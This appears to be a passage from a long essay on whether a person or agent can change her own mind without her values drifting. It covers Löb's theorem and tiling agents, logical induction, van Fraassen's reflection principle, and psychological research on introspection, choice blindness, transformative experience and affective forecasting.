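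An agent that acts only on proofs would naturally rely on its successor's proofs being correct. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. Trusting itself here means being able to prove that if it can prove the statement, then the statement is true.

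The reason is that a sentence can refer to its own provability. Let S be "this change is safe", and suppose the system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true". Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if I can prove L, then S is true".

1. If the system could prove L, it could also prove that it had proved L. Putting the two together, it could prove S.
2. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if I can prove L, then I can prove S".
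3. Adding its trust in itself about S, it can prove "if I can prove L, then S is true".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has now proved L. It can confirm that it has done so, and S follows.

The derivation used no information about the change, so it would work equally well for a deadly change or for the statement "0 = 1". A system that trusted its own proofs of every statement could prove every statement, including false ones, which would make its proofs worthless.

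In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described what this means for self-modification. Before an agent of this kind approves a successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent would have to trust itself in the way that Löb's theorem makes useless. It can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this failure to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

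The obstacle extends beyond machines that prove theorems. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy contain the rules used in Löb's argument, so they become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem and still plausibly describe human-like knowledge and belief.

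There are ways around it for the successors, too. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper suggests allowing the successor to think but not to act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean leaving parts of its code off limits.

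People rarely prove anything about their future selves and instead judge that they will probably still be sensible. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, though he didn't show that such reasoners would leave themselves intact. Demski and colleagues have since sketched proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

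Their more realistic proof still needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future decisions as well as if it already knew them, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Finally, its decisions at different times must fit together. In their example of how this can fail, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and has to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other self presses red is above two thirds, it does better to press red, so two selves who each reason sensibly can end up with $5 instead of $10.

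Demski and colleagues add that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. This limit seems to apply to people as well.

### What logical induction repairs

Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The usual argument for obeying its laws is that anyone who violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that is certain to lose her money overall. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the reasoner does and has worked out everything that follows from it, which no real person has done.

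Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes the standard by requiring only that the reasoner's beliefs be hard to exploit. No reasonably simple and quickly computed betting strategy can make unlimited money from them. Such a reasoner can hold beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox, and it comes to trust its later beliefs in a qualified, probabilistic way. This partly solves the problem that Löb's theorem raises, because it shows that a reasoner with limited time can have some well-founded confidence in its own future thinking.

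The theory doesn't show that such a reasoner would preserve its goals. The reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the theory governs beliefs but provides no suitable rule for acting on them. Demski worked with Martín Soto on adding one, but the resulting decision theory was poor, and they did not prove that an agent using it would choose not to modify itself. Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about what might fill the gap.

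### Deferring to later beliefs

Philosophers had already argued about when a person should trust her future beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r. This means that her current probability for a claim A, supposing that she will later give it a probability of r, should also be r. If she learns that by tomorrow morning she will be 80 per cent sure of rain, she should be 80 per cent sure tonight.

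David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to the reflection principle is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose a woman knows she is about to take it and will soon be 99 per cent sure that she can fly. Under the principle, she should already be 99 per cent sure, which would be absurd. She should expect to hold the belief without letting it affect what she believes now.

Van Fraassen had defended the principle with a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can indeed profit from her. Before the drug she would sell the bookmaker, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and afterwards she would buy an identical one for 99 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 98 cents whether or not she can fly. Christensen answered that this doesn't make her present belief irrational. A bookmaker can profit in the same way from a husband and wife who share their money and disagree about something,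 and neither need be irrational.

Most people would defer to a later self who had learned something and ignore one who had been drugged. Someone carefully changing her own mind has to decide whether each proposed change is more like learning or more like being drugged, which may be hard to tell when the change affects how she reasons. If she expects to be more confident in her judgment afterwards, that is a reason to trust the change only if she already has grounds to think it would improve her judgment.

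The murder pill also shows why reflection cannot apply to goals as it does to beliefs. If Gandhi's later self has looked into where to find his victims, Gandhi should perhaps accept its opinion on that, but he has no reason to accept its opinion on whether to kill them.

### Which assumptions people fail

The table sets out the main assumptions behind these results and what follows when a person doesn't meet them.

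| Assumption | How a person can fail it | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| She judges each future by her present goals | She picks changes for how content she will be afterwards | She has a motive to change her goals |
| She knows how each change will affect her later choices | The change has effects she can't foresee | The guarantee is gone |
| She always makes the best choice | She settles for options that are nearly as good | The guarantee is gone, and large losses become possible |
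| Her goals are separate from her beliefs and habits | She has grown fond of what began as a means | The guarantee is gone |
| She is indifferent to modifying herself as such | She dislikes tampering with her own mind | The guarantee is gone, but drift is probably less likely |
| She can rely on her later self's reasoning | The change distorts her judgment | The guarantee is gone |

Most of these failures do not show that a person's values will drift. The theorems give conditions that guarantee goals will survive, but goals can also survive without them. A stubborn man who reasons badly and distrusts every drug might keep the same values all his life while meeting almost none of the assumptions in the table. His distrust could even protect his values better than good reasoning would. Everitt and colleagues note that the easy way to prevent dangerous modifications would be to make the agent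 dislike them, though this would also block useful ones.

The result about imperfect choice is more worrying because it shows a specific way that small mistakes can lead to a large loss. But this is a worst case, and nobody has shown how often people's mistakes take that form.

The exception is a reasoner who consistently judges changes by how content she will be afterward. The proof about the hedonistic agent shows that she would do best by replacing her goals with ones that are always satisfied. This counts as drift if she would not have approved of the result beforehand, and the contented drug taker would not have.

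## How well people know their own values

Premise 1 of the stepwise argument is that the careful self-modifier knows her present values. She examines herself again before each change, so her answers need to be consistent as well as accurate.

People can use introspection to learn what they feel now, what they value, or why they did something, and they can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, a woman can know that she values honesty and have no idea why she lied to a neighbour last week. The most famous evidence against introspection is about how people explain their behaviour, and premise 1 could be true even if they explain it badly.

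### Explaining one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their view, someone who explains why she took a job is mostly applying a general theory about why people take jobs. Her explanation will be right when the real cause was easy to notice and is something people expect to have that effect. Otherwise it will be wrong, though she will give it just as fluently.

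In one experiment they reviewed, Valins and Ray (1967) recruited people who feared snakes. The participants watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. Some slides showed snakes, and others showed the word "shock", followed by an electric shock. The false heartbeat sped up at the word but never at the snakes. The experimenters then asked each participant to approach a boa constrictor and touch it if they could. Participants went closer than a comparison group who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless. The usual explanation is that participants inferred from their calm "heartbeat" that snakes did not frighten them much. Yet when the experimenters asked them directly how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign of reduced fear.

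Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the comparable studies. People's behaviour or bodily reactions changed, but their descriptions of their feelings did not. Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators how closely these descriptions correlated with the behaviour or bodily reactions. Only three could still supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

These results suggest that feelings can be hard to report, but the participants may have been as frightened as they said and gone closer to the snake for some other reason. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. These critics reanalysed one of Nisbett's studies with more suitable statistics and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

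In a well-known study, shoppers tended to prefer the right-most of several identical pairs of stockings but did not mention its position when they gave their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on this study are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper could be right that she chose a pair because it seemed the finest, without knowing why it seemed so. Similarly, a woman could know that she cares about honesty without knowing which of her grandmother's stories made her care, and she needs to know only that she cares in order to guard that value.

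### Defending an answer one never gave

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They let people make a choice and then secretly presented them with a different one. They call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

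In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how, in three of the 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

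A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a value, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to each rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

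The trick used a slip of paper lightly glued over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed in place. If she had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email, her form now showed strong agreement that they should. The experimenter asked her to read three of her answers aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain them.

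Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, even though the researchers also counted a reversal as caught if the participant said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the transcripts and found that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

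Participants missed reversals of general principles, the nearest thing in the survey to values, about as often as reversals of current issues. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Participants did notice more often when they felt strongly about the particular statement, but they still missed about 31 per cent of reversals when they had marked the very end of the scale.

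The participants' mistake was understandable, because the form had their own marks on it and people do occasionally misread a question. The statements also concerned disputes in which most people can see some merit on each side. The study did not ask anyone to read aloud a statement that their brother's welfare did not matter to them, and it is hard to believe that half of the participants would have gone on to explain why they agreed with it.

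People who fail to notice that their stated opinion has been altered have not necessarily lost the original one. In one experiment, 88 people rated how likeable faces seemed, and they missed about 41 per cent of the ratings that the experimenters altered. When the experimenters revealed that they had changed some ratings and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in only 3 per cent of the trials.

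### Whether the false answer lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, examined what happens to people's opinions after their survey answers are altered. In two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked how far they agreed with 12 policy statements by drawing on a line on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out where their mark was and confirmed it, while the rest also explained their reasons. Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

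Participants again accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the share of answers that had moved across the midpoint from where the participant first put them.

| Type of answer | Minutes later, first and second experiment | A week later, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
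| Never altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect somewhat. People tended to accept reversals of opinions they held less confidently, and some of those opinions might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those that participants corrected, because the software chose at random which ones to alter. In the first experiment, altered answers moved about 13 points further towards the false position than unaltered ones, on a 100-point scale. A week later the difference was about 5 points. In the second experiment, the figures were 12 and 7. So one false report about a person's opinion can shift that opinion for at least a week, but the average shift is modest.

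Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had explained it changed their opinions about one and a half times as much as those who had only confirmed it, and nearly twice as much after a week. This is a problem for someone who relies mainly on introspection to protect her values, because explaining an attitude may strengthen it even when she has misidentified it. Two other findings weaken this evidence. People who had to explain their answers also caught more of the reversals, so the false answers they accepted may have been about their weakest opinions. And among the accepted answers, longer explanations did not go with larger shifts.

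Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have said and done, much as they work out other people's. Someone who faintly remembers disagreeing, but sees a form showing that she agreed, can sensibly settle somewhere between the two. The researchers don't conclude that people are irrational or that political attitudes are worthless. On average, the answers that weren't altered hardly changed over the week. The experiments concerned specific policies, and Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether false feedback could make people more altruistic, fair or patriotic.

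One result supports the idea that careful thinking helps people keep their values while changing their own minds. In the second experiment, people who did better on three short puzzles that reward careful thinking also caught more reversals, while involvement in politics made no difference.

### Asking in a better way

If people miss a swap because they never attended closely to their choice, attending more closely might help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the choice-blindness procedure but had an expert guide participants in describing some of their choices. In this technique, called the elicitation interview, the interviewer discourages people from explaining what they did and helps them describe, moment by moment, what went on in their minds. With this guidance, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared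 with 20.4 per cent in the original study by the researchers' count.

This large difference suggests that some choice blindness comes from how people introspect, and that better introspection could reduce it. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but hold that certain mental acts can make the process accessible. Memory could also explain the difference. Someone who has just described a choice in detail will probably remember better what she chose, and so recognise the wrong option when she gets it, whether or not she has learned anything about how she decided. The experiment also relied on an expert, whose help the careful self-modifier isn't allowed to use. She might learn the technique and practise it alone, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

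In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to premise 1, namely whether people can report how much various things matter to them when they choose. In their first experiment, 237 people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. The homes differed in nine respects, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the participants rated how much each had counted in their choices.

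To check the ratings, the researchers inferred the true weights from the choices. The standard model gives each feature a weight w and each home a score x for that feature, between 0 and 1. The value of a home is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.575 to her. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.64, so she will pick the second. Given 100 such choices, a computer can search for the weights that best predict them. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as judging homes by a single feature, because only 40 per cent of participants across their studies used the full sum.

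The reported weights matched the estimated ones closely. The correlation for each participant averaged 0.80, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It averaged 0.86 in a repeat with newly generated homes, and 0.57 in a third experiment, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Around half of the participants in the two experiments with homes relied on only one feature, which is easy to report. When everyone who relied on a single feature was excluded, the averages for the three experiments were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

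Those participants might have been inferring their weights from their behaviour or from general ideas about what people want in a home, as Nisbett and Wilson describe. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger more for a more accurate report of the weights behind them. The strangers' reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films. The strangers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, even though they weren't paid for accuracy.

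Introspection is the natural explanation for this advantage, though the researchers don't claim to have proved it. Participants may instead have remembered earlier choices or already known, for example, that they hate small flats. If they were relying on such knowledge, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they were not.

People knew less about how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people know what matters to them better than they know how they turn it into a decision. If so, the sceptics' best evidence is consistent with the result about weights.

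Morris and colleagues asked decision scientists to predict the outcome of the experiments with homes. The scientists expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights, and just 3 of the 147 predicted 0.80. The field had evidently become too pessimistic about choices of this sort.

The experiments do not show that people can weigh their deepest values equally well. The stakes were low, participants saw each home as a table of features, and the instructions told them to notice how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues point out that in social choices people may prefer not to know what influences them, or not to admit it. They also found that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so people can't tell how well they know themselves from how insightful they feel.

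### What friends and relatives report

Because 100 choices between tables can't reveal a person's real values, researchers also compare people's reports of their own values with reports from people who know them. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) did this for values and for the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure, such as extraversion. The median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.47 for four broad groups of values, 0.50 for a set of values specific to the participants' culture, and 0.51 for personality.

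With a correlation of 0.5, a woman and her friend would agree roughly two times in three on whether she cares about something more than the average person does, compared with half the time by chance. Agreement on personality is about as good, though reviews of many personality studies usually find somewhat lower average correlations, between about 0.3 and 0.45. Values can't be seen directly the way talkativeness can, so the similar level of agreement suggests that people's descriptions of their values reflect something real in how they live.

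However, people can agree with their friends about their own values and still be wrong. If a man tells everyone that he cares about the poor but never gives them anything, he and his friends may all wrongly believe that he cares. When people and their friends disagree, readers cannot tell from the figures who is mistaken, and some of the disagreement comes only from imprecise questionnaires. The comparison also ranks people against one another, and does not rank each person's own values. A woman may know that she cares more about her family than most people do, but not know whether she would put her family before her work.

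### Philosophers' doubts

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people never observe their own values directly. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people can introspect sensations and images, but learn about their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. On his view, a woman who hears herself think "I should ring him" and feels a pang of guilt interprets these as signs that she cares about her brother. A friend who saw her reach for the phone would also be interpreting signs, but with less evidence. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), he says the only difference is that some evidence, such as one's inner speech and visual imagery, is unavailable to anyone else.

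Most people feel that they know what they want directly, without interpreting themselves. Peters (2017) sets out Carruthers's reply to this, which draws on studies of people who confidently give false accounts of their own attitudes. Even nodding can affect which attitudes people report. The participants don't realise that they are interpreting themselves, and they too feel that they know their attitudes directly. So the feeling can't show that people know what they want without interpretation.

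This argument undermines an appeal to how self-knowledge feels, but leaves premise 1 largely intact. People often interpret well, and a person has far more evidence about herself than anyone else. Participants' advantage over strangers in the experiments by Morris and colleagues fits Carruthers's theory as well as it fits direct introspection, since only the participants had access to their thoughts and images while choosing. But the theory does imply that a person can misread herself in the ordinary ways that people misread others, for example by taking a polite phrase in her own head as proof of affection.

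Eric Schwitzgebel extends the doubt to conscious experience, which Carruthers mostly does not question. Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect patiently. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He introspects and sincerely finds no anger, but he is wrong, and she can tell from his face. Such errors seem more likely with faint or mixed feelings than with a toothache. But someone carefully changing her own mind would have to rely on faint or mixed feelings to know, for example, whether she resents her brother a little.

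Some defenders of self-knowledge think looking inward is the wrong way to find out what one thinks. Richard Moran, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that people can often answer a question about their own attitude by considering what the attitude is about. A woman can find out whether she believes it will rain by looking at the sky. Similarly, she could find out whether she values honesty by asking whether honesty is worth caring about, and her conclusion would express her attitude instead of reporting on it. Experiments on how people explain their past behaviour don't test this kind of knowledge.

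Introspection works better for beliefs than for values. In Callard's account of the music learner, a person can judge that she ought to value something she does not yet value. A woman who considers whether her brother's happiness matters will conclude that it does, even if she mostly wants his admiration. She learns which value she approves of, but not how much of her behaviour depends on it.

### What she can report well enough to guard

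A person carefully modifying her own mind can probably trust her report of the values she holds strongly and often has to weigh against other things. If she says she loves her brother and would give up a good deal for him, the evidence gives her little reason to doubt it. Strongly held opinions are harder to reverse, opinions that nobody interferes with stay stable from week to week, and people can report fairly accurately how much different factors influence their choices. None of the experiments here tested love for a brother, so this example is a reasonable extrapolation from them.

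She should be much less sure of her position when principles conflict in ways she seldom has to settle. If she writes down today that privacy matters more to her than security, she may be recording an answer whose opposite she would have defended just as readily. Preserving that exact answer would mean treating it as firmer than it ever was, so she would do better to record that she cares about both.

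People find it even harder to report whether they value something for its own sake, because the answer depends partly on why they act. A woman who helps her brother can see that she helps him and that she would be upset if he were unhappy. To learn whether she wants his happiness or his admiration, she would have to know which one motivates her, and the evidence on self-knowledge is least encouraging when people explain their own actions. She may also have a motive for getting it wrong. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on the subject, says the most commonly cited reason people lack such knowledge is that they have motives for keeping things out of awareness. It may help a little to imagine whether she would still help him if he never found out, but her answer would be a prediction about herself and could also be wrong.

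The careful self-modifier has the most trouble with attachments she has never put into words, such as the shopper's fondness for her old route. In the experiments with homes, the researchers listed nine features and participants only had to say how much each one mattered to them. The self-modifier has to write the list herself, and she won't check how a change affects something she left off it.

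## Whether people can foresee how a change will affect them

Premise 2 of the stepwise argument is that the careful self-modifier can foresee what a proposed change will do to her. Some of this is medical knowledge, such as whether a drug has dangerous side effects. She must also work out, using only her current mind, what she will feel and care about after the change.

### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't foresee how some changes will affect them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. All the vampires you meet recommend it, including an old friend who is sure you would be happy but says you would have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul thinks people can face the same difficulty when they consider having a child, emigrating or joining the army. She calls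 an experience transformative if it is so new to a person that they can't know what it is like until they have it, and it also changes something central to what they care about.

Her argument that people can't choose such experiences in the ordinary way goes roughly as follows.

1. A careful chooser works out how good and how likely each outcome is, and picks the option that does best overall.
2. In many big decisions, how good an outcome is depends largely on what it would be like to live that life.
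3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
4. So the chooser can't say how good that outcome would be.
5. The experience will also change her preferences. Even if she could put a value on the outcome now, the person who lives with it may value it quite differently.

Thinking harder doesn't help, because only the experience itself supplies the missing information.

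Many critics attack step 3. Paul compares becoming a parent to seeing colour for the first time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several philosophers who find parenthood less mysterious. Harman thinks that anyone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what it is like. Kind suggests that a person with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by scaling up from babysitting. Arpaly blames poor forecasts on details that don't occur to people. For example, people may not think of the fact that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though it is obvious once someone mentions it.

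Paul answered Harman that a person with enough similar experience may already know what parenthood is like, in which case having a child would not be transformative for her. This saves the argument but limits it to changes unlike anything the person has experienced. Better concentration might feel much like the careful self-modifier's best working days, so she could probably imagine it, but she probably could not imagine having a new sense. Arpaly's explanation may be more worrying for her, since the willpower slider in Mandik's story killed its user through a combination nobody had thought of, not through a feeling that was impossible to imagine.

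### Knowing what one will care about

By the standard of prior endorsement, someone carefully changing her own mind needs to know what she will care about afterward more than how it will feel. A childless man can know that he would probably care more about his child than about his career if he became a father, and can approve or object, without knowing how that devotion feels. So the failure of imagination in step 3 doesn't by itself prevent people from foreseeing what they will value.

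But Paul thinks the feeling and the new values are connected, because people who have a transformative experience learn things about it that they couldn't have learned from any description, and these discoveries change their priorities. Someone who can't imagine the experience may therefore be unable to work out which of her values it will change, or in which direction. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people much kinder and others much more callous. A recruit can know this and still not know which will happen to him.

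A change in values need not come from a new experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that new preferences might arise alongside a new experience without being caused by it. A direct edit to the brain might even alter someone's values without giving her any remarkable experience. To foresee the result, she would need to know what the edit does, and imagining it vividly would help her little.

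### Learning from people who have already changed

One reply to Paul is that someone making a choice can rely on people who have already had the experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking inside seems perfectly rational. Paul objects that someone who relies on others this way is not choosing based on what the experience is like, and that for such a personal decision she ought to judge the experience's value for herself.

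When values are at stake, happy reports can't show that a change is safe, because a contented drug taker would also report a good experience. The vampires' enthusiasm is suspect for the same reason, and Paul wonders whether Dracula's bite twists their desires. It would be better to ask them what they care about now than whether they are glad they changed. If they honestly answer that they enjoy drinking blood and no longer mind whose it is, you know enough to refuse, even without knowing what being a vampire is like.

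Statistics about other people help someone only if she knows which group she belongs to. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of all mothers describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't assume that her chance is one half.

The same problem could easily affect the careful self-modifier. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who have had a certain edit still love their brothers and sisters, and that the other 5 per cent are mostly people who had really wanted admiration. To judge how well the 95 per cent figure applies to her, she has to know whether she wants her brother's happiness or his admiration, which is the kind of question people find especially hard to answer about themselves. A weakness in premise 1 would therefore also weaken premise 2.

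A person considering an edit to her own mind may consult published statistics, but asking a friend who has had the edit would go beyond introspection and reasoning. The statistics exist only because other people had the edit first and answered researchers' questions, so the first person to try an edit has none to consult.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Good statistics don't resolve step 5 of Paul's argument. If a person's preferences will change, it isn't clear which ones she should base her choice on. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew suggests that she should think of herself as a group of selves with different values. Her present self decides for the group, so it should give some weight to the values of the later selves who will live with the result. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

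Suppose a man now scores life as a parent at 2 out of 10 and life without children at 5, but would score parenthood at 9 once he had a child. If we ignore his past selves and give his present self a weight of 0.6 and his later self 0.4, parenthood is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8. Assuming he would keep scoring life without children at 5, he should stay childless. With equal weights, parenthood is worth 5.5 and he should have the child. Pettigrew accepts that his theory leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, so two people with identical forecasts could reasonably make opposite choices.

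Pettigrew deals with uncertainty about future preferences by using evidence about how other people's preferences have changed, which can sometimes indicate the direction of change. He cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. A prospective emigrant could therefore predict something about her future values even if she cannot imagine her future life.

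Paul raised two objections in 2022. The first is that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was how to choose for her own future. The second is that it assumes scores from different selves are comparable, so that the father's 9 represents a higher value than the childless man's 5. Pettigrew has a technique for putting the scores on a common scale, but whether any such technique works is an open question.

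A person limited to introspection and careful reasoning may weigh her present values against the ones she would have later, because weighing them is a form of reasoning. But this method isn't designed to preserve her values, and it may lead her to give some of them up. If a drug would make her delighted with her brother's silence, her later self's delight counts in favour of taking it. She could give that self very little weight, but then she would be relying on her present values for protection, and the weighing would add hardly anything.

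### Predicting feelings

Psychologists have studied how well people predict their own reactions, mostly for emotions, and they call these predictions affective forecasts. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes a common error called the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. One cause is that they focus on the event and overlook everything else that will be going on in their lives. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover.

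Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the usual way of measuring the bias exaggerated it. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be a few days after it. The analysis covered 238 supporters of Barack Obama and 156 of John McCain. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and others how happy they would feel about Obama's victory. With either wording, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain's about 3.

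After Obama won, students' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked how happy they were in general, McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, by 0.48 standard deviations. But when the researchers asked about the election result, McCain's supporters were almost exactly as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were very slightly happier than they had expected.

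A second study suggested why. At least three quarters of the students asked to predict their happiness "in general" took this to mean how they would feel about the election. Researchers who compared these predictions with the students' later answers would therefore have been comparing answers to two different questions.

Wilson and Gilbert disagreed in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), arguing that Levine and colleagues' review of earlier experiments omitted many contrary studies and misclassified others. For one disputed group of experiments, which asked people about a particular event immediately after it, the review had found essentially no average error (−0.01 standard deviations). Wilson and Gilbert calculated 0.50, or 0.35 without the most controversial studies.

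In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues rejected the new figures and reported another experiment. Some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. They predicted 4.9 out of 9 on average. Others read the full article and rated their feelings at different moments.

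| When readers rated their feelings | Average rating out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.3 |
| After questions about how well written the article was | 3.4 |
| After a neutral two-minute video | 2.9 |

The difference between the prediction and the immediate rating was small enough to be due to chance. So how large the error appears depends heavily on whether people are still thinking about the event when researchers question them. The two sides disagree about how well people predict their feelings while the event is on their minds, but both accept that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood.

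This suggests that a person can predict fairly well whether she will feel regret when she thinks about a change, but she will probably overestimate how much the change will improve her mood in the long run.

### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied predictions about personality, values and tastes among more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They concluded that people of every age think they changed a lot in the past but have now more or less finished changing. They recruited nearly all the participants through the website of a French television programme, and about four in five were women.

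To study values, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 adults to rate how important ten basic values, including security, success and hedonism, were to them. Half of the participants then filled in the questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared predicted and remembered changes over the same years of life. For example, they compared the changes 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 with the changes 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. People predicted less change in their values than people ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants, but it was still present among those over 50.

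The study's obvious weakness is that it did not follow the same people over time. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that it relied on people's memories of themselves, and memories of past attitudes can be inaccurate. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed, the 30-year-olds might have been right about how much they would change.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this problem for personality. They used data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two sets of results was 0.52, where 1 means no change. Participants in their own study remembered almost the same amount of change (0.51) but predicted less (0.65). This suggests that the predictions were mistaken, although the two groups took different tests. The researchers had no such check for values.

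Berreby reported a subtler criticism by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Another part of the study asked people whether their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend, would be the same in ten years. Suppose each has an independent 30 per cent chance of changing. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Someone who predicts no change for all five may therefore still expect at least one of them to change.

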